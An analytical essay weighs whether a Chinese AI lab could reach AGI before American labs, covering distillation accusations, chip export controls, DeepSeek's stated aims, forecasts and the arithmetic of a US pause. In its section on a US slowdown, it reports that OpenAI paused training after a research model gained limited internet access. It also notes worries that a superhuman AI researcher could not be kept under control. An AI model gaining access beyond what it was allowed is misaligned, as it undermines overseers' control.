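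Early in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 100 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the text DeepSeek's V3 trained on, but 25 times what DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) calls the practice "systematic industrial espionage" and says that Chinese labs create thousands of fraudulent accounts to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice, and the White House science office has published a memo on it.

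The accusers are competitors, so independent evidence matters. DeepSeek says that the OpenAI answers in V3's training data came from ordinary web pages and were not collected deliberately. Analysts have compared models by the words and phrases they use most, and some infer that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight such comparisons deserve. Anthropic cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that called distillation a "back door" on which the labs' business depends.

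Stronger evidence that distillation is useful to Chinese labs comes from what happened after American companies tightened their defences against it. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It didn't, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026).

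How much compute distillation saves is uncertain, and nobody has measured it directly. DeepSeek's distilled version of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%, but a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. The American open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Its makers also used other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times" without closing it. That is about the size of the missing factor in the calculation above, so distillation could account for much of the shortfall.

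Distillation is a poor way to take the lead, however, because it requires a teacher model that already has the ability being copied. A Chinese lab could use distillation to nearly catch up with American labs and then overtake them with its own reinforcement learning, but for that last step it would have to rely on its own chips and ideas. American companies can also prevent distillation of their best models by not releasing them.

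### Chip rules, and ways round them

The US Commerce Department first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, which DeepSeek used for V3. The department banned the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia then offered the H20, which is poor for training models but good for running them. In April 2025 the department required licences for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. A few months later the department agreed to allow sales again. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

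Some chips reached China illegally. Anthropic mentions a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Amodei had argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but can hardly hide $10 billion.

Renting was probably the larger gap, because the rules covered where chips went but not who used them over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia. The total amount rented is very uncertain, and the analysis *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it anywhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* says the loophole closed on 31 May 2026, when the department extended its licensing requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but those companies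 could still rent chips that others had bought.

With the rule of 19 November 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) aims to stop Chinese companies from getting round the limits on shipments by renting remote access to chips (BIS, 2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A chip's score is its top speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the same figure.

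A frontier lab can do very little with 750 H100s. At the speed DeepSeek got from its chips when training V3, they would take six and a half months to train Kimi K2 Thinking, a model already a year old. Spreading the work over several sites doesn't avoid the limit, because the rule counts linked data centres together. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

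Cornelißen, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if the rule cuts off all its overseas compute. That would put Kimi K4 in the middle of 2027. The rule could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. All these claims come from anonymous insiders, and companies hoping for looser rules have some reason to overstate the harm. But data centres in Asia have started looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, so their owners evidently take the rule seriously.

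Members of Congress are pushing for stricter controls. By May 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill against distillation, though a bill needs much more than committee approval to become law. House Democrats are also seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). But the November rule came from the administration, which can loosen it again.

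### Do the controls work?

The best evidence that they do is how few chips China makes. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, and Chinese factories can't yet make enough of it. Wing VC, an investment firm and so not the strongest source, thinks the shortage limits Huawei to 250,000 to 300,000 of its 910C-class chips in 2026. US and allied controls also keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China.

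Chinese labs are short of computing power. Moonshot stopped taking new Kimi K3 subscriptions within days of the launch because it lacked the compute to serve them (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap with American AI may be widening.

Anthropic builds on this evidence in its paper on 2028. In one scenario, Washington closes the loopholes on chips and distillation, and American models lead by 12 to 24 months. In the other, the loopholes remain open, and China stays a few months behind or catches up. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the US with 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under the formula above, an 11-fold advantage gives a lag of 10 to 21 months, so Anthropic's range is plausible, if a little high.

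Critics can point out that the lag averaged seven months during years when the controls were in force. Anthropic answers that the controls have been "incredibly successful" and that Chinese labs kept up through loopholes. That may be true, but it is hard to test because any lag would fit it. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of unfounded confidence and unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. The November rule should provide a better test. If Chinese labs lose their overseas chips and the lag still doesn't grow by the end of 2027, the case for controls will look much weaker.

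The other objection is that controls push China to build its own industry. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that restrictions did spur Chinese substitutes. They also found that Chinese developers copied open AI projects to work on much more often around major US policy announcements, while the rate among American developers hardly changed. This is a correlation, and it concerns interest in open models more than the supply of chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began. Huawei's falling share doesn't settle the matter either, because its output could grow even as its share fell from 4% to 1%, if Nvidia's output grew more than fourfold.

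A Chinese lab's chance of reaching AGI first depends heavily on when AGI arrives. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but it is far less sure about the longer run. If export controls do speed up Chinese chip-making, Chinese labs would probably not benefit until the 2030s, which would be too late if an American lab had already built AGI.

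## Stated aims, forecasts and the ways a Chinese lab could come first

Chips and access to American models limit what a Chinese lab can do, but a lab must also want AGI enough to spend scarce chips on it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has wanted it from the start. In May 2023, the month his hedge fund named the new company, he told 于 (2023), "We're going to do AGI." The interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, was for Waves, a publication of the Chinese business site 36Kr. Liang ruled out building applications and admitted that this decision put off venture capitalists.

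### Liang's route to AGI

Liang repeated the aim to Waves in July 2024, in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, and guessed that AGI was two, five or ten years away. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones, with a factor of two due to weaker model design and training and another factor of two due to learning less from their data. He said the problem was bans on chip shipments, not money. He also thought that Chinese AI would always be a follower if its developers only imitated.

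Liang's latest remarks come from a leak. He spoke to potential investors for nearly four hours in May 2026, and transcripts spread on Chinese social media in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed them, according to Feng (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published 52 of the remarks in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) and warned that some wording may differ from the original, so the exact words deserve little weight. But the main point, that Liang is committed to AGI, has separate support. A month before the leak, Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, cited an unnamed source who said Liang had repeatedly told the investors this.

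In the leaked remarks, Liang treats AGI as DeepSeek's one main line of work and compares the route to climbing stairs. Reasoning was the step for 2025, and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) are the step for 2026. Next comes continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. An employee who has spent two months in an office knows what to do when the boss says "call Xiao Wang over", but today's AI can't replace that employee because someone has to tell it who Wang is and where to find him. Liang says nobody has found a good method for continual learning yet. Once a model can learn this way, he expects it to do everything people can do, including developing its own successor. He expects that change to be long and gradual, with robots coming last.

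Liang attributes the gap with the US to resources and says that talent hardly differs. According to the supposed full transcript, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. If that is right, outsiders greatly overestimated its supply in January 2025, when they credited it with 50,000 Hopper chips. Liang estimates that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, and the largest Chinese ones only tens of billions. He says that training a model of the American size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford it even with the whole 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) from its funding round. Liang was asking investors for money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to stress hardware.

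Liang hopes to cut the gap with American labs to six months, or three, with a fraction of their compute, which would still leave China second. He is certain that DeepSeek will build AGI if his team stays together, but he doesn't promise to build it first.

### What Beijing wants

Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers don't aim for AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). They want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and have run national programmes for this since 2017. *China is running multiple AI races*, from Brookings, where Chan works, describes a similar emphasis in Chinese industry, but names Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who talk about AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the usual story of a two-country race misleading. However, the most recent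 assessment, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, though it may never reach the top.

A company can pursue AGI even if its government hasn't made it a goal. OpenAI and Anthropic started work without a national AGI programme, and DeepSeek depends less on the state than most Chinese companies its size. Jiang reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into its funding round, which keeps him in control.

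Beijing does, however, have some control over which chips Chinese labs can buy. After Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to Chinese customers, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. The restrictions may make sense if China wants independence from American suppliers in the 2030s, but they hurt a Chinese lab trying to build AGI before then.

### Estimates from insiders and forecasters

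At the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and several start-ups gave the closest thing to a probability. They put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20%, and one speaker called even that "highly optimistic". *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (eWeek, 2026) credits the estimate to the speakers jointly. One of them, Lin Junyang (also known as Justin Lin), the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute and were putting large amounts of it into next-generation research, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve customers. If he is right, Beijing's push for widespread use of AI competes with AGI research for the same chips.

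Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI and become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful. He thought a Chinese company could be the world leader in AI in three to five years, as has happened with electric vehicles. But he said China would need better chips and more willingness to take risks on new ideas.

All of them had an interest in the answer. Alibaba needs more chips, so Lin benefits if people believe that compute determines who wins. Yao was new in his job and presumably had researchers to recruit. Tang Jie of Z.ai had less to gain from saying that unreleased American models might be widening the gap, since his investors would rather hear the opposite, so I give his view somewhat more weight.

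The 20% figure also covers a Chinese company overtaking American labs by about 2029 to 2031, which is slightly different from reaching AGI first. If an American lab builds AGI in 2027, a Chinese company could still take the lead in 2030 without having been first to AGI.

Other forecasts are less useful. An older post, *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower*, gives 70% confidence that the US is "much more likely" to be first to transformative AI, at least if it arrives within five to 15 years. That wording is ambiguous, as a commenter complained, and the remaining 30% is not China's chance of winning. The Information reports that two markets on Manifold, where people bet play money, made Google DeepMind the favourite to develop AGI first, though a favourite among many competitors can still have less than a 50% chance of winning.

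Forecasters foresaw that China would get close to the American labs. On the Metaculus forecasting question *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), 136 forecasters put the chance at 83%, and the question resolved yes in May 2024. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. Kimi K3 has already led a narrower leaderboard, for web design, but a lab can top a leaderboard without being close to AGI.

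### Trend lines that cross

The simplest case for a Chinese lab coming first rests on extrapolating trends in model scores. In July 2026, scaling01 found that Chinese models would pass American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 if both trends held, with Moonshot passing Anthropic in February. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the extrapolated trends never cross.

The ECI arithmetic shows how much would have to change. To make up Kimi K3's 18.5-point deficit to Claude Fable 5.2 within two years, while the best American score goes on rising by 14 points a year, Moonshot would have to gain

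14 + 18.5 / 2 ≈ 23 points a year

It had been gaining 13.8. A pace of 23 isn't unprecedented, because scaling01 estimates Anthropic's at 25 if Mythos Preview is included, but Anthropic has far more compute.

The trend lines may cross on the other index because its scores are capped at 100, which leaves the leaders less room to improve. After correcting for this, scaling01 still found that Moonshot and Z.ai had reached higher peak rates of improvement than the American labs. The blogger also suggests that catching up is easier than leading, that labs can train for well-known benchmarks, and that Chinese labs distil American models. A lab that catches up by copying can no longer do so once it draws level, so a follower's trend line is poor evidence of how fast it would improve once ahead.

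### A method that needs less compute

A Chinese lab could also find a better way to train models. This is more plausible because Liang has already said he thinks continual learning is the missing step. If that is the last major obstacle and DeepSeek solves it before other labs do, even a few months' head start might be enough for it to reach AGI first.

If the discovery only makes training more efficient, the gain has to be very large. To cancel a tenfold shortage of compute, DeepSeek's methods would have to be ten times as efficient as American ones, and as recently as 2024 Liang thought Chinese methods were a quarter as efficient. The advantage would also last only until American labs adopted the method. Liang says he will probably openly release even DeepSeek's strongest models, though he could delay publication.

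China does have many labs that might make such a discovery. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of companies with competitive models and argues that this makes surprises more likely. Suppose that 20 labs each have a 2% chance of finding the decisive method. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

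But the labs read the same papers and try similar ideas, so their chances aren't independent. They also divide a small supply of chips, which lowers each lab's chance. Liang complains in the leaked remarks that too many Chinese companies do the same work, and thinks two large and two small ones might be enough. Gul doubts that any one Chinese company will ever beat the top American labs on every measure, and expects different companies to lead in different fields, as ByteDance has done in video. AGI requires a single system with broad abilities, so separate leads in different fields wouldn't amount to it.

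### Equal chips

According to the leaked transcript, Liang expects to show within a year that the software for Chinese chips works as well as Nvidia's, partly because AI can now write much of it. Gul reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model without any Nvidia chips. Liang describes the remaining hardware gap as "four times plus two years", meaning that four of Huawei's 950-series chips do the work of one Nvidia GB300 and that Huawei delivers its systems two years after Nvidia does.

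The shortage of Chinese chips is a bigger problem than their slower speed. At four Huawei chips per GB300, matching Liang's 50,000 GB300s would take 200,000 Huawei chips for training alone, and research would require more. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000. Chan reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, though other estimates of its output are much lower. If Huawei makes that many and they suit the job, Beijing could supply one giant training run by giving a single lab about 27% of the year's production. It would have to take those chips from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which need them to deploy AI as widely as Beijing wants.

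Equality between the two countries is much further off. Chan says Chinese chip factories aim to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. Huawei now produces less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia. A fivefold increase would still leave it below 20% of Nvidia's current output, and Nvidia's output is growing too.

### An American slowdown

The remaining possibility is that American labs stop, or slow down enough for a Chinese lab to pass them. Suppose that they pause for D months. Let F be the Chinese lab's forward-looking lag, in months, when the pause begins. Let m be the number of months of work that the American labs have left before AGI, and let k be how many times as long the Chinese lab takes over that last stretch. The American labs arrive after D + m months and the Chinese lab after F + km, so the Chinese lab is first only if

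D > F + (k − 1)m

If both labs work equally fast, k is 1 and the pause only has to exceed the forward-looking lag. But a Chinese lab that learns from American models also slows down when no new ones appear. If the lag is 11 months, the American lab has a year of work left and the Chinese lab would take 25% longer to do that work, the pause would have to exceed 11 + 0.25 × 12 = 14 months.

Actual pauses have been far shorter. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. In July, scaling01's central estimates of the forward-looking lag ranged from 8.6 to 11 months, so a Chinese lab would need 24 to 30 such pauses in a row to close that gap. The lag behind unreleased models is probably longer. OpenAI also paused alone,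 which gave Anthropic and Google a chance to gain ground.

A longer halt is now plausible. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. A year-long halt in the US alone might let a Chinese lab reach AGI first, but an agreement that also bound Chinese labs would not. CNAS notes that in May 2026 the two countries' leaders told their representatives to set up a channel for talks on AI.

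A slowdown can also be partial. If American labs dropped to half speed when they were m months from AGI, they would take 2m months to reach it, the same delay as a pause of m months. If the labs' speeds were otherwise equal, a Chinese lab would win only if m were greater than its forward-looking lag.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The main argument against all these routes is that AI now helps to build better AI, and that the lab with the best models gets the most help. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's internal models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or 29 points a year instead of 15. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. On those figures, AI alone multiplies the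 pace by

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. Their new extrapolations range from February 2027 to mid-2028.

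If an American lab moves at 1.7 times the old pace and a Chinese lab at the old pace, the American lead grows by 0.7 months of progress every month. After a year, an eight-month lead would have grown to more than 16 months of work at the old pace. A Chinese lab may get the same speedup once its own models are good enough. It would then follow the same path and reach AGI eight months after the American lab.

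METR's numbers are uncertain, however. Under other assumptions about how difficult the tests are, the pace could have increased by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. METR acknowledges that the 80% is a guess, and it redacted the evidence that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but took no part in the study and hadn't seen the unredacted report. Mowshowitz notes that many people remain sceptical of the new forecasts.

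Another reply is that research also needs chips for experiments, so even excellent AI researchers would soon have to wait for computers. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the scenario's answer that better researchers also get more out of each chip. About half of AI's scaling since 2020 has come from such improvements. This dispute matters much more for when AGI arrives than for who builds it, because American labs have both more chips and better AI researchers, and so have the advantage whichever of the two limits progress.

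The better argument for China is that its labs may also benefit from using AI to speed up AI research. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, according to scaling01, and such code speeds up experiments. Liang says that DeepSeek builds its models first of all for its own developers. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Theft would bring a Chinese lab almost level, but only after an American lab had built such a system. The Chinese lab would then have to outpace a rival with more chips to come first, unless that rival had stopped. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to stop, and an international agreement to follow, because they don't expect companies to have a superhuman researcher under control in time. Faster progress at American labs strengthens the case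 for stopping, which raises the chance of the slowdown that a Chinese lab would need.
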